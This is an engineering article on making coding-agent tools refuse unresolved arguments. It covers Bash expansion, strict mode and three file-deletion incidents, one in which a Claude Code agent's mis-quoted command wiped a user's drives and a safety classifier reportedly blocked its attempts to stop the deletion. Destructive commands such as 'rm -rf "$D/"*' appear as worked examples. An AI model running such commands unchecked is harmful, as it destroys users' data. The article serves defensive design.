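# Designing agent tool interfaces that fail closed when arguments cannot be resolved

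## What a tool can do when an argument does not resolve

A coding agent is a large language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and issues commands until it finishes a task or needs its user. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, date the first such systems to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code. An agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of text in which the model names an operation and supplies its arguments, the values the operation needs, such as a file path or the identifier of a database record. Before the operation can run, a program has to find the file or record that an argument names, a step called argument resolution. When this step fails, the tool can stop or carry on with some other value.

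### From the model's text to a running command

In the setup described in Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation, the model only names a command, and the developer's application runs it and returns the output. That application is the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model, including the tools and the rules on which commands may run. Harnesses vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven, has roughly 100 lines of code and a single tool, a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), while Claude Code has 43 tools.

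For example, a user keeps notes in the folder `/home/ana/docs`, and the shell variable `DOCS` holds that path. The model issues a harmless command, `ls "$DOCS/"`, to list the folder's contents. The dollar sign marks `DOCS` as a variable.

1. The model writes the call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, reproduces one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: it carries the tool's name, an identifier for the call, and a block of arguments with the command and the directory to run it in. At this stage `$DOCS` is five characters of text.
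2. The harness unpacks the arguments and passes the command to a shell.
3. The shell carries out expansion, which means that it replaces variables and wildcards by their values. `"$DOCS/"` becomes `/home/ana/docs/`.
4. The program `ls` starts with that one argument and asks the operating system for the directory. The operating system follows the path, through any links, to a real place on the disk.
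5. The harness collects the listing, adds it to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

Programs that have no information about the task resolve the argument in steps 3 and 4. The model gets back a listing that doesn't include the expanded argument. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from model to program into five hops and reports the same gap in the records that researchers use to diagnose failed runs. Those records contain the call and its result, but not what each program along the way received.

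### An unset variable

If `DOCS` has no value, Bash, the usual shell on Linux, substitutes an empty string without raising an error. The command becomes `ls "/"`, which lists the top directory of the file system. That directory exists, so `ls` prints its contents and reports success. A model that reads the output closely might notice that `bin` and `etc` are odd names for a folder of notes, but nothing in the result marks it as an error. Bash would make the same substitution in a command that deletes files.

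Bash behaves this way because the empty string is a valid value for a variable (*Bash Reference Manual*), and people who write scripts depend on it. A build script may keep optional compiler settings in a variable and leave it empty when there are none. Bash cannot distinguish that use from a missing folder path from the text of the command alone.

GNU's *Shell Parameter Expansion*, a page of the Bash manual, lists ways to specify what happens when a variable is unset or empty. `${DOCS:-/tmp}` substitutes `/tmp`, while `${DOCS:?}` produces an error message and prevents the command from running. Without the colon, `${DOCS?}` tests only whether the variable is set, so it accepts an empty value. These checks must be written into each command. Strict mode, a group of settings that turns unset variables and failed commands into errors, changes the default for a whole script.

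Agents can also lose variables between calls, which seldom happens to people at a keyboard. A model may set `DOCS` in one call and use it in the next. Claude Code runs each Bash command in a separate process, and according to Anthropic's documentation, environment variables do not persist between them, so the second call lists `/` unless something else sets `DOCS`. The agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) also starts a new Bash session for every command. The setup in the *Bash tool* documentation keeps one Bash process alive across calls, so the second call lists the notes. Whether an argument resolves can therefore depend on the harness, even when the model and the user's files are the same.

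### Four kinds of failure

An unset variable is only one way for resolution to go wrong.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | It has no value, an empty value or no existing target | `ls "$DOCS/"` when `DOCS` is unset |
| Ambiguous argument | It matches more than one target | "Replace `return None`" in a file with four such lines |
| Wrong argument | It resolves to a real target, but not the intended one | "Replace lines 40–52" after someone has added a line above them |
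| Altered argument | It was correct when the model wrote it and changed before the program received it | `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)` |

In the last example, from Yang and colleagues, the JavaScript statement has lost its quotation marks, so it refers to a variable named "test" instead of printing that word.

The distinction matters because a guard against one kind may not catch another. Checking that the target exists stops a nonexistent path, and checking that only one target matches stops an ambiguous edit. Lines 40–52 pass both checks because they exist and there is only one set of them. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built checks that inspect shell commands and file edits before they take effect. These checks use the text of the action and the state of the machine, without access to the model's intention, and assume the action will run as written.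 They therefore miss a valid path to the wrong folder and any change made after the check. Yang and colleagues compare what each program received with the call the model emitted, which exposes alterations but counts a mistaken path as correct if it arrives intact.

A missing or ambiguous argument can also turn into a wrong one. Once Bash has expanded `"$DOCS/"` to `/`, an existence check placed between the shell and `ls` would pass it, because `/` exists. A guard against missing arguments therefore has to run before expansion. A tool that takes the first candidate for an ambiguous match can likewise act on the wrong one. When Althoubi allowed this in an edit tool that looks for an exact match, the share of edits that landed in the wrong place rose from zero to 2.0%.

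### Failing open and failing closed

When a tool cannot establish a value it needs, it fails closed if it does nothing and reports why, and fails open if it substitutes another value and proceeds. An ordinary shell fails open on unset variables, but `${DOCS:?}` makes it fail closed for one command.

Those terms describe a tool's rule. To describe the outcome, Althoubi distinguishes clean failures from silent ones. In a clean failure, the tool refuses the action or the action has no effect, and the agent gets an error it can read. In a silent failure, the action takes effect on the wrong target and raises no error. The `ls` command that listed `/` was a harmless silent failure. If the model had asked for `ls "$DOCS/drafts"`, the shell would still have failed open by expanding the path to `/drafts`. The failure would have been clean on most machines, but only because they happen to have no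 `/drafts` directory, so `ls` would have returned an error.

Silent failures are worse than reported ones because most remedies are triggered by an error. An agent retries after an error message, and a system that rolls back changes usually does so after one too. Tests can catch a misplaced edit, but only if they cover the part of the file it damaged.

A tool that fails closed must take no action and give an accurate, readable reason for the failure. In the working sessions that Yang and colleagues analysed, 306 commands that the model had written correctly failed with a parse error because something changed them in transit. Each error appeared to the agent as a mistake in its own text. The agents recovered 162 of these failures by retrying, gave up on 30 after retries and never retried the other 114.

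### Fail-safe defaults

The preference for refusal is older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for systems that many people share. One was fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and permit it only under specified conditions.

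The argument for denying access by default rests on what happens when the designer makes a mistake. If a mechanism grants permission explicitly, a mistake tends to refuse access to someone who should have it. People notice this quickly, because an employee left off the list of people who may open a file will complain. If a mechanism instead lists who is excluded, a mistake tends to let in someone who should have been on the list, and this may go unnoticed in normal use.

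Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about access rights, so applying the principle to argument values is an extension. Taken literally, the principle allows `ls "/"`, because both the user and the agent are entitled to read that directory. Smith (2012), reviewing how the 1975 principles had fared, gives the extension some support. He counts fail-safe defaults among the five that still thrive, and observes that security specialists often narrow the idea to "deny by default", while the original wording also suits safety and control systems.

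As in access control, developers are more likely to notice a tool that refuses too often than one that refuses too rarely. Excessive refusals produce errors from the first day, and developers can loosen the tool, whereas the results of substituting values too freely look like successes. The remedy from access control carries over less well. An access system can check a list of permissions, but no list exists of the targets users have in mind. A tool can therefore refuse when a value is absent or when two targets match, but it has no comparable basis for refusing a wrong argument. The response to a refusal also differs, since an employee without access goes to an administrator, while an agent reads the error and may try another route.

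### The price of refusal, and where to build it

A checker that refuses everything is, in Althoubi's phrase, "trivially safe but useless". His full shell checker caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Every false alarm came from comparing a command's options with the tool's help text, which the checker had read incompletely. Two simpler tests, whether the command parses and whether the program exists, flagged no valid commands and still caught half of the invalid ones. Refusal is less likely to block valid commands when the question has an exact answer, such as whether a variable is empty. Even so, a blanket ban on empty variables would stop the build script with no optional settings.

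Failing closed has a larger downside for edits. On files that had changed since the agent read them, an edit tool that required a clear match applied 51% of edits correctly, against 98% for a tool that accepted looser matches. The looser tool put 2.3% of edits in the wrong place, and the strict one almost none. At those rates, the strict tool rejects about twenty sound edits for each corrupted file it prevents, which is worthwhile if nothing else will catch the corruption but not if tests will. Althoubi generated the file changes artificially, so the ratio may differ in real work.

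If a tool refuses a call and the agent cannot find the right value, the agent has to ask someone, and an agent running overnight may wait until morning for the answer.

Developers can build the halt into the harness or the model, and existing agents do both, sometimes for the same rule. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness records which files the agent has read in full and rejects edits to any others. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) instead puts the read-before-edit rule in the model's instructions. Under the same instructions, the model should respond to a "file not found" error by searching for the correct path before it retries, and ask the user if the failures continue. Developers can also try to train these habits into the model so that it doesn't need written instructions.

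Unlike an instruction, which works only when the model follows it, a check in the harness gives the same result whichever model is running. The harness is also better placed to catch a missing or altered argument, because the model has no access to what the shell substituted or what the program received. But the model is better placed to catch a wrong argument, such as the wrong folder, because only the model can compare the folder with the user's request. The harness can confirm that the folder exists, and a sandbox can limit the damage by restricting what the command can read, write or contact.

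## Three deletions caused by an empty variable, 2015 to 2026

The command `ls "/"` did no harm because `ls` only reads. If the command is `rm`, which deletes files on Unix, the same empty variable can erase a disk. This has happened to users of a games program, research groups at a Japanese university and a historical society in India. People wrote the scripts that caused the first two deletions, and an agent wrote the command that caused the third.

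Such commands usually run `rm` with two options. The `-r` option deletes directories and their contents, and `-f` skips confirmation prompts and ignores missing files without a message. The effect of an empty variable depends on the characters next to it. Suppose `D` should hold a folder's path but is empty.

| As written | After expansion | Result on an ordinary Linux machine |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$D"` | `rm -rf ""` | Deletes nothing, reports no error |
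| `rm -rf "$D/cache"` | `rm -rf "/cache"` | Deletes nothing unless a `/cache` exists, reports no error |
| `rm -rf "$D/"` | `rm -rf "/"` | Refuses, with an error |
| `rm -rf "$D/"*` | `rm -rf /bin /boot /dev /etc ...` | Deletes everything the user has permission to delete |

The refusal in the third row comes from `--preserve-root`, an `rm` safeguard that many Linux distributions switch on by default. It doesn't help in the fourth row because the shell replaces the asterisk with a list of names before `rm` starts, so `rm` receives ordinary directories, not `/` itself. A reader made this point in the comments on GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015), after another reader had recommended the safeguard as a workaround.

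### Steam for Linux, January 2015

Steam is Valve's program for buying and running computer games. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces the text of issue 3671, which a user called keyvin opened on Valve's public bug tracker on 14 January 2015. He had moved Steam's folder to another drive and left a symbolic link, a pointer to the new location, in the old place. Steam didn't start, and it still couldn't find its files when he pointed it to the new folder. Then it crashed, and when he started it again it reinstalled itself. Everything looked fine until he noticed that Steam had deleted every file his account owned, from the top directory down, including those on a 3-terabyte external drive that held his backups. He had copies of most of the important files in the cloud, and called the episode a huge hassle but not a disaster.

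The fault involves two lines of `steam.sh`, the script that starts Steam on Linux. One works out which folder Steam is in:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
```

The other empties that folder so that Steam can reinstall itself:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

Above the deletion, a programmer had left the comment "Scary!".

The first line sets `STEAMROOT` using a method that a comment in the script calls "a bit non-obvious". `$0` is the name used to start the script. `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, which normally turns a file's path into the path of its folder. `cd` changes to that folder, and `&&` runs the next command only if the change succeeds. That command, `echo $PWD`, prints the absolute path of the current folder. The surrounding `$( )` captures the printed text, which the script stores in `STEAMROOT`.

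In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues trace how this goes wrong when someone runs the script from its own folder using only its name. The table follows their account for a copy of Steam in `/opt/steam`.

| Step | Started as `sh /opt/steam/steam.sh` | Started as `sh steam.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| `$0` | `/opt/steam/steam.sh` | `steam.sh` |
| `${0%/*}` | `/opt/steam` | `steam.sh` (no slash, so nothing to cut) |
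| `cd` | Succeeds | Fails, because `steam.sh` is not a directory |
| `echo $PWD` | Prints `/opt/steam` | Does not run |
| `STEAMROOT` | `/opt/steam` | Empty |
| `"$STEAMROOT/"*` | Everything in `/opt/steam` | Everything in `/` |

The value becomes empty when `cd` fails. Virtual Curiosities attributes the empty value to the earlier cutting step, but that step returns a name without a slash unchanged. `cd` prints an error message, but to a separate error stream, and `$( )` captures only ordinary output. The script never checks whether the assignment worked. Typing `./steam.sh` in the same folder would have been safe, because that name contains a slash and shortens to `.`, the current folder.

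The deletion runs with the permissions of whoever started Steam. On an ordinary account, it therefore leaves the operating system's files alone but removes the user's, which are harder to replace. This includes files on any backup drive or network share that the account can write to.

The deletion required both an empty `STEAMROOT` and a call to `reset_steam`, the function that contains the `rm` line. This function runs only when Steam tries to remove and reinstall itself after a failed start. According to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024), a second unset variable seems to have triggered it. Hackaday also describes a user called doofy, who lost files after starting `steam.sh` directly with debugging on and was the first to point to the `rm` line.

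The explanation by Lazarek and colleagues may not cover keyvin's case, because he started Steam in the usual way after moving its folder. Valve could not reproduce the deletion. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*, the company said a "handful of users" were affected and promised additional checks while it investigated. The bug could be fixed without knowing the cause, because a check beside the deletion works however the variable came to be empty.

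The function had a precaution, but it relied on the same variable. In a thread that wpegg (2015) started on the forum of the games shop GOG, a member who had looked through the code noticed that `reset_steam` first checks for a file called `$STEAMROOT/steam_dev.cfg` and returns without deleting anything if the file exists. When `STEAMROOT` is empty, the script checks for `/steam_dev.cfg` instead. Ordinary machines don't have that file, so the deletion goes ahead. The member suggested that worried users create it, but didn't guarantee that this would work.

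The `rm` line alone doesn't show that its variable might be empty, because the variable is assigned 342 lines earlier. Lazarek and colleagues count 83 explicit branching points in between. The 2015 version of ShellCheck, the standard checker for shell scripts, gave no relevant warning. The latest version warns about the line, but also gives that warning for the repaired script. The paper's tool, SaSh, works through a script's possible runs using symbols in place of actual values. It reported the deletion in the full 450-line script after 4.8 seconds and gave no such warning for the repaired one.

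Valve's repair was already in the test version of Steam by 17 January, when a GamingOnLinux reader posted it:

```
if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]; then
    rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
fi
```

Two days later, Valve's *Client Update* (2015) listed the fix for all users and described the fault as "a rare bug where Steam could delete user files when failing to start".

The test stops this bug, but it only partly fails closed. When `STEAMROOT` is empty, the three lines skip the deletion without reporting why, and the script continues with the variable still empty. keyvin's report had suggested that if moving the folder could lead to this, Steam "should probably just throw up an error". The `${STEAMROOT:?}` form from the Bash manual would have done that.

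Valve's test is also easy to defeat by accident. Lazarek and colleagues describe a variant of the script in which the final slash moves from the `rm` line to the end of the assignment. If `cd` fails, `STEAMROOT` then holds `/` instead of being empty, so the test would still let the script delete everything in `/`. ShellCheck's latest version also misses this variant. Lazarek and colleagues add that an attacker could start the original script in a way that sets the folder to `/home`, which is not empty either.

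Readers have proposed stronger checks. In January 2015, a GamingOnLinux reader wanted the script to confirm that `STEAMROOT` was a directory, which catches the empty string but accepts `/` and `/home`. A commenter on Hackaday's 2024 article suggested a stricter check, in which the script resolves the real path and deletes only if that path exists, is a folder, has at least three parts and contains the word "steam". This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to paths, so the script refuses to delete in cases that nobody anticipated. It would also refuse to delete some legitimate installations, such as one in a folder called `/games`.

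A check for an empty path could not have caught a related hazard in Steam's Windows uninstaller, which deletes the folder that contains Steam. A user who had installed Steam directly in `C:\Program Files\`, instead of in its own folder, would lose the other programs there too. Valve's support page warned such users not to run the uninstaller. The path is correct, and the mistake is assuming that everything in the folder belongs to Steam.

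### Kyoto University's supercomputer, December 2021

Valve's script was written incorrectly. At Kyoto University, the old and new versions of a backup script may both have been correct, but the deletion happened because the old one was replaced while it was still running.

On 16 December 2021, Kyoto University told users of its supercomputer that a problem with the backup program had destroyed files in `/LARGE0`, a large storage area (*【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage*, 2021). The university at first feared the loss of nearly 100 terabytes, but its corrected figures were about 77 terabytes and 34 million files, from 14 research groups. The deletion ran from 17:32 on 14 December to 12:43 on 16 December, a little over 43 hours.

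Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, explained the cause in a letter that the university published on 29 December. The backup script contained a `find` command to delete log files older than 10 days, according to the letter as quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. `find` searches a directory and everything below it for files that meet given conditions. HPE had revised the script to "improve visibility and readability". Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University* reports from the same letter that HPE overwrote the script while it was still running, "resulting in undefined variables". HPE said it had not been aware of this side effect and admitted a "lack of consideration" in its release procedure.

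The side effect exists because Bash doesn't load a whole script before it starts. It reads part of the file, runs the commands there and returns to the file for more. If somebody overwrites the file in the meantime, Bash continues from the same position in the new text. HPE described the command in words, so the following script is only an illustration, with invented names:

```
LOGS=backup-logs
copy_files
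find "/LARGE0/$LOGS" -type f -mtime +10 -delete
```

1. Bash reads the first line and sets `LOGS`.
2. It starts `copy_files`, which takes hours.
3. During those hours, an engineer installs a tidier version of the script, in which the variable is called `BACKUP_LOG_DIR`. The new version sets it at the top and uses it in the `find` command, so it is correct when it runs from the beginning.
4. `copy_files` finishes and Bash returns to the file. It is already past the top, so it never runs the line that sets `BACKUP_LOG_DIR`.
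5. Bash reaches `find "/LARGE0/$BACKUP_LOG_DIR" -type f -mtime +10 -delete` and expands it to `find "/LARGE0/" -type f -mtime +10 -delete`.

That last command deletes every file in the storage area that nobody has changed for more than 10 days. Other forms of the command would have had the same result. For instance, if the variable had stood alone without quotation marks, `find` would have received no starting directory, in which case the GNU version searches the current directory.

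The university's dates fit this kind of command closely. The lost files had not been updated since 17:32 on 3 December, exactly eleven days before the deletion began. `find` rounds a file's age down to whole days, so "more than 10 days" means at least eleven. The cutoff stayed at 3 December although the deletion went on for almost two more days, as it would if a single `find` process had measured every file's age from its own start time. The age condition therefore seems to have worked as written, and only the directory was wrong.

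Deleting only old files is a sensible precaution for logs, because old logs are seldom useful. With research data, the same age limit protected the files people were working on but allowed the deletion of finished results and older data sets, which their owners were less likely to miss immediately.

The university could not restore the files of 4 of the 14 groups from backup. RCR Wireless' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* puts the unrecoverable part at about 28 terabytes and 25 million files, which is just over a third of the lost volume but almost three quarters of the lost files. The university's notice and the HPE statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *77TB of Research Data Lost Because of HPE Software Update* both place the loss in `/LARGE0` itself, so the script deleted originals, although the Tom's Hardware article describes them as backups.

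HPE accepted "100% responsibility". Kyoto University stopped the backup program on the day it announced the loss. According to a later notice from the university, the repaired program no longer contains the faulty part and uses a method that involves no deletion. When a file disappears from the original storage between two backups, the backup system now keeps its copy for about a week, storage permitting, instead of deleting it immediately.

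These repairs don't depend on anyone foreseeing how a variable might become empty. Removing the deletion leaves no command for an empty variable to misdirect, and the week's delay gives people time to notice a loss from some other cause. A check at the top of the script, where programmers often put them, could have been skipped like the assignment, because Bash had already passed that point when the new text arrived. To work in this case, a check had to be next to the `find` command or part of it. HPE could also have avoided mixing old and new text by saving the new script as a separate file and then renaming it over the old one, since a running shell keeps reading the old file.

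### The Mythic Society, July 2026

Since 2021, the Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, has run a project to record the region's old stone inscriptions, temples and coins before urban growth destroys them. Udaya Kumar P L, a former IT professional, directs the project. On 19 July 2026, he was using Claude Code, with the model Fable 5, for routine maintenance on a Windows computer when the agent set out to clear a web application's cache. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a security blog article, describes what followed, drawing on a report Udaya filed as GitHub issue 82165. The losses and the order of events rest on his account, but anyone can check how the command expands by reading its text.

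The command has two parts. The first looks for cache folders inside one directory of the web application:

```
find /var/www/pawtucket/app/tmp -maxdepth 1 -type d -name "*ache*"
```

The pattern `*ache*` matches both "cache" and "Cache". The second part, which follows the option `-exec`, tells `find` what to run for each folder it finds:

```
sudo -u www-data sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {} \;
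```

This starts a second shell, `sh`, under the account `www-data`, which web servers commonly use. The second shell runs the quoted text as a script. `find` replaces `{}` with the folder's path, which the script receives as its first argument, `$1`. The agent evidently meant the script to delete the contents of `$1`.

Bash, the outer shell, reads the line first, and the script is in double quotes. Double quotes protect spaces and asterisks but not variables.

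1. Bash replaces `$1` by its own first argument. It has none, so the script becomes `rm -rf ""/* 2>/dev/null`.
2. `find` locates a cache folder and puts its path in place of `{}`.
3. `sudo` starts the second shell as `www-data` and passes it the altered script and the path.
4. The second shell reads `""/*` as `/*` and replaces it by the contents of the top directory.
5. `rm` starts deleting them.

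The correct path reached the second shell in step 3, but by then the script no longer contained a `$1` that referred to it. Single quotes around the script would have prevented the deletion, because Bash does not expand variables inside single quotes. The second shell would then have expanded `$1` to a folder such as `/var/www/pawtucket/app/tmp/cache`.

The computer ran Linux in a virtual machine inside Windows, using Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2). WSL2 makes the Windows drives available as the Linux directories `/mnt/c` and `/mnt/d`. `/*` includes `/mnt`, and `rm` follows directories onto other drives unless the user tells it not to. keyvin lost his external drive in the same way, because Linux had mounted it under `/media`.

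The CyberSec Guru attributes the reach of the deletion to elevated privileges, including "root escalations" that supposedly come with deleting from the top directory. This is mistaken, because `sudo -u www-data` gives the second shell the limited rights of the web server's account, and `rm` gains no further rights as it moves through directories. The command could reach the Windows drives because WSL2, in its default configuration, gives every Linux account the same access to Windows files as the Windows user who started it. `www-data` could therefore delete Udaya's files, although it could not have deleted most of the Linux system. The article also reports that the command wiped out the Linux installation, including live databases, which is harder to explain because databases normally belong to accounts whose files `www-data` cannot delete.

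Udaya says the deletion ran for about four minutes and removed files from several unrelated projects on both Windows drives. The Mythic Society lost more than five years of documentation, roughly 15% of its records according to the article. Some of the lost photographs were the only ones of their sites. He tried two recovery programs, which listed the names of the deleted files but returned their contents as zeros. The article attributes this to TRIM, a function by which the operating system marks blocks on a solid-state drive as no longer needed, so that the drive can erase them in advance. On an older magnetic disk, much of the data would probably have survived until something overwrote it.

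The most serious claim in the account is that a safety classifier, a program that screens the agent's actions, blocked the agent's attempts to stop the deletion. The agent reportedly noticed that files were disappearing and tried to end the process, then tried to shut down the Linux environment with `wsl --terminate`. According to The CyberSec Guru, the classifier blocked these attempts twice because it classified them as interference with the user's running work. The deletion ended only when Udaya shut down the environment by hand. This account rests on his report alone. According to the article, no human at Anthropic had replied to him by early September, so the company has neither confirmed nor disputed it.

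If the claim is right, it exposes a gap in the rule of doing nothing when in doubt, because refusing a command is safe only if nothing harmful is already under way. During a deletion, refusing a command to stop lets the damage continue, so a harness needs to treat stopping a process the agent started differently from other actions. Udaya has called for hardware-level overrides, so that no software check can prevent an emergency stop.

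The article also criticises checks that search a command for dangerous patterns before it runs. It argues that such a check would not have recognised the `$1` in this command as the top directory. It proposes inspecting the command after expansion and blocking any deletion aimed at the top directory or a Windows drive. That would have caught this command only if the check had also covered expansion in the second shell. After Bash's expansion, the deletion was still text for `find` to pass to another program, and the list of directories did not exist until the second shell produced it. A check after expansion also needs a list of forbidden targets. It can block `/*`, which nobody sensibly deletes, but it would miss a deletion that an empty variable had redirected to a less conspicuous folder.

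The article reports only one repair, which the Mythic Society is making itself. It is spending 1.5 million rupees, about 18,000 US dollars, on network storage and off-site tape backups. These would limit the loss from another such command but would not make one less likely.

### How the empty value got through

Every program in these incidents ran as written. Bash replaced an empty variable with nothing, `find` selected files or folders that met its conditions, and `rm` deleted the paths it received. No step treated the empty value as an error, and each step's output was valid input for the next, such as the pattern `/*` or the directory `/home`. When `rm` started deleting keyvin's files, its arguments were a list of existing directories, with no sign that a variable had been involved.

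Steam's script came closest to catching the fault, since `cd` failed and printed an error, and the `&&` after it prevented the script from printing a wrong path. But the script then stored the empty output as the result, which left later commands no way to tell that `cd` had failed. The Bengaluru command discarded even its error messages by ending in `2>/dev/null`, presumably to keep the output tidy. `www-data` had no permission to delete most of the Linux system, so `rm` should have produced a long series of "permission denied" messages within moments, but the agent received none of them.

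Steam's script had assigned an empty string to `STEAMROOT`, while the variables in Kyoto and Bengaluru had never been set. Strict mode treats these two cases differently.

Correcting the faulty code also helps more in some of these cases than in others. Valve corrected one line and protected everyone who ran Steam on Linux afterwards. Kyoto University's new backup program will run many times. The agent in Bengaluru wrote its command for a single use, so correcting the quotation marks now would protect nobody. The next agent to clear a cache will write a new command and could make the same mistake. Checks for single-use commands have to be in place before the agent writes them, in the shell's settings, the harness or the model's behavior.

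## Shell strict mode and what it stops

Bash can do some of this checking itself. The usual way to switch on strict mode is a single line, which applies to every later command in the same shell:

```
set -euo pipefail
```

In `set -euo pipefail`, `-e` makes the script exit when a command fails, `-u` makes it exit on an unset variable, and `-o pipefail` makes a pipeline report a failure if any command in it fails. The habit of starting every new script with this line dates from the mid-2010s, according to BashFAQ 105, a wiki page on why `-e` often surprises users. Two of the three contributors who sign the page's conclusions advise against `-e`.

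### The parts of the convention

A Unix program returns a number, its exit status, when it ends. Zero means success, and any other number conventionally means an error. With `-e`, Bash exits as soon as a command returns a non-zero status, with certain exceptions.

```
cd "$HOME/project/build"
rm -rf ./*
```

Suppose a script runs `cd build` and then, on the second line, deletes everything in the current folder. If there is no `build` folder, `cd` fails, but by default Bash still runs the second line and empties whatever folder it was already in. With `-e`, Bash exits when `cd` fails, before it deletes anything.

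The `-u` setting covers variables. *Enable safer failure behavior*, an online Bash lesson, illustrates it with a misspelling:

```
target=/var/www
rm -rf "$targt/cache"
```

With `set -u`, Bash stops at `$targt/cache` with the message `targt: unbound variable`. Without `-u`, `rm` would receive `/cache`. However, GNU's *The Set Builtin* limits the check to unset variables, so a variable set to an empty string passes. It also exempts `$@` and `$*`, which stand for all of a script's arguments.

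A pipeline passes the output of one command to the next, and its exit status is normally that of the last command alone.

```
pg_dump shop | gzip > new.gz
mv new.gz backup.gz
```

In this script, `pg_dump` exports a database and `gzip` compresses the result. If the export fails immediately, `gzip` still succeeds on empty input, and the second line replaces the last good backup with an empty one. With `pipefail`, the first line returns the failure status of `pg_dump`, but the script continues unless the programmer also sets `-e` or tests that status.

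`-u` also needs `-e` in one common situation:

```
DIR="$(dirname "$TARGT")"
rm -rf "$DIR/"*
```

`dirname` returns the folder part of a path, and `TARGT` is again a misspelling. Bash runs the text inside `$( )` in a subshell, a copy of itself. `-u` makes the subshell exit with an error, but the main script continues and stores the empty output in `DIR`. Because `DIR` is now set, `-u` raises no error on the second line, and `rm` starts deleting from the root directory. If `-e` is also on, the failed assignment ends the script before `rm` runs.

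### Narrower guards

`${VAR:?}` stops the script if the variable is unset or empty, whereas `-u` stops it only if the variable is unset. A programmer can put a message after the question mark, as in `${DOCS:?no notes folder given}`, and GNU specifies that Bash prints it as the error. This is useful with an agent because the message can include the name of the missing value and where to find it.

ShellCheck warns when a risky deletion leaves out `:?`. The page for that warning, *SC2115*, uses Steam's deletion as its example of bad code and `rm -rf "${STEAMROOT:?}/"*` as the correction. It lists no exceptions. Even a variable set by a simple, obviously correct command needs the check, because the variable will be empty if the system can't start another process.

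Bash's `failglob` setting, described in GNU's *The Shopt Builtin*, makes it an error for a wildcard pattern to match no file. By default, Bash passes an unmatched pattern on unchanged, so `rm -f *.log` looks for a file literally named `*.log`, finds none and reports nothing. The `nullglob` setting removes the pattern instead, so `ls *.log` becomes `ls` and lists the whole folder, which is a clear case of failing open. `failglob` also breaks commands that contain an unquoted web address such as `https://example.com/search?q=notes`, because the question mark is a wildcard and the address matches no file.

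According to GNU's *Treating / specially*, `rm`'s `--preserve-root` safeguard was meant to guard against a stray space, as in `rm -rf / tmp/junk`. The commands that change files' owners and permissions, `chown`, `chgrp` and `chmod`, have the same option but leave it off by default, even though they work through a disk faster than `rm` does. If an agent runs `chown -R www-data "$APP/"` with `APP` empty, `chown` therefore won't refuse the command.

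The `--one-file-system` option makes `rm` skip any directory that is on a different file system from the argument it started with. GNU's *rm* manual recommends it for deleting a directory where someone may have mounted `/home` and forgotten about it.

In PowerShell, version 1 of `Set-StrictMode` raises an error when a script uses a variable that has never had a value, except inside a double-quoted string, where scripts often build paths. Version 2 and later cover strings as well. Like `-u`, they accept a variable that holds an empty string.

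### The settings against the three commands

The table shows the effect of each guard on the commands from Steam, Kyoto University and the Mythic Society. The Kyoto column uses the illustrative command with the variable `BACKUP_LOG_DIR`. The last row assumes each command has been translated into PowerShell.

| Guard | Steam: `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` | Kyoto: `find "/LARGE0/$BACKUP_LOG_DIR" ... -delete` | Mythic Society: `sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* ..."` |
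|---|---|---|---|
| `set -e` | Stops at the earlier assignment, because `cd` fails there | No effect: nothing fails before the deletion | No effect: nothing fails before the deletion |
| `set -u` | No effect: the variable is empty but set | Stops: the variable is unset | Stops: the outer shell has no `$1` |
| `pipefail` | No effect: no pipeline | No effect: no pipeline | No effect: no pipeline |
| `${VAR:?}` | Stops | Stops | Stops |
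| `failglob` | No effect: `/*` matches | No effect: no wildcard | No effect: `/*` matches |
| SC2115 | Warns | No warning: the command is `find` | No warning: the `rm` is inside a quoted string |
| `--preserve-root` | No effect: `rm` receives `/bin`, `/boot` and so on, never `/` | No effect: `find` does the deleting | No effect: `rm` receives `/bin`, `/boot` and so on |
| `--one-file-system` | Spares other drives, deletes the rest | No effect: `find` does the deleting | Spares the Windows drives, deletes the rest |
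| `Set-StrictMode`, version 2 or later | No effect: the variable is set | Stops | Stops |

Strict mode would have stopped all three, but through different options. The Steam result is the least certain because it depends on a failed `cd` having emptied the variable, which may not be what happened to keyvin, the user who reported the bug. It also depends on how Valve's programmer wrote the assignment. BashFAQ 105 points out that `export`, `declare` and `local` look like assignments but are commands that return their own status. If the line had begun with `export STEAMROOT=`, the export would have succeeded despite the failed `cd`, and `-e` would not have stopped the script. However, `-u` might have prevented the deletion indirectly, since Hackaday attributes the call to Steam's reset function to a second variable that really was unset.

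`set -u` addresses exactly the fault at Kyoto University, where the revision renamed the variable passed to `find`, according to The Stack's translation of HPE's letter. But the setting would have helped only if the old version of the script already contained it, because Bash would have skipped a `set -u` added at the top of the new one. ShellCheck could not have helped, whatever warnings it had for `find`, because it examines a script as saved, and both versions may have been correct.

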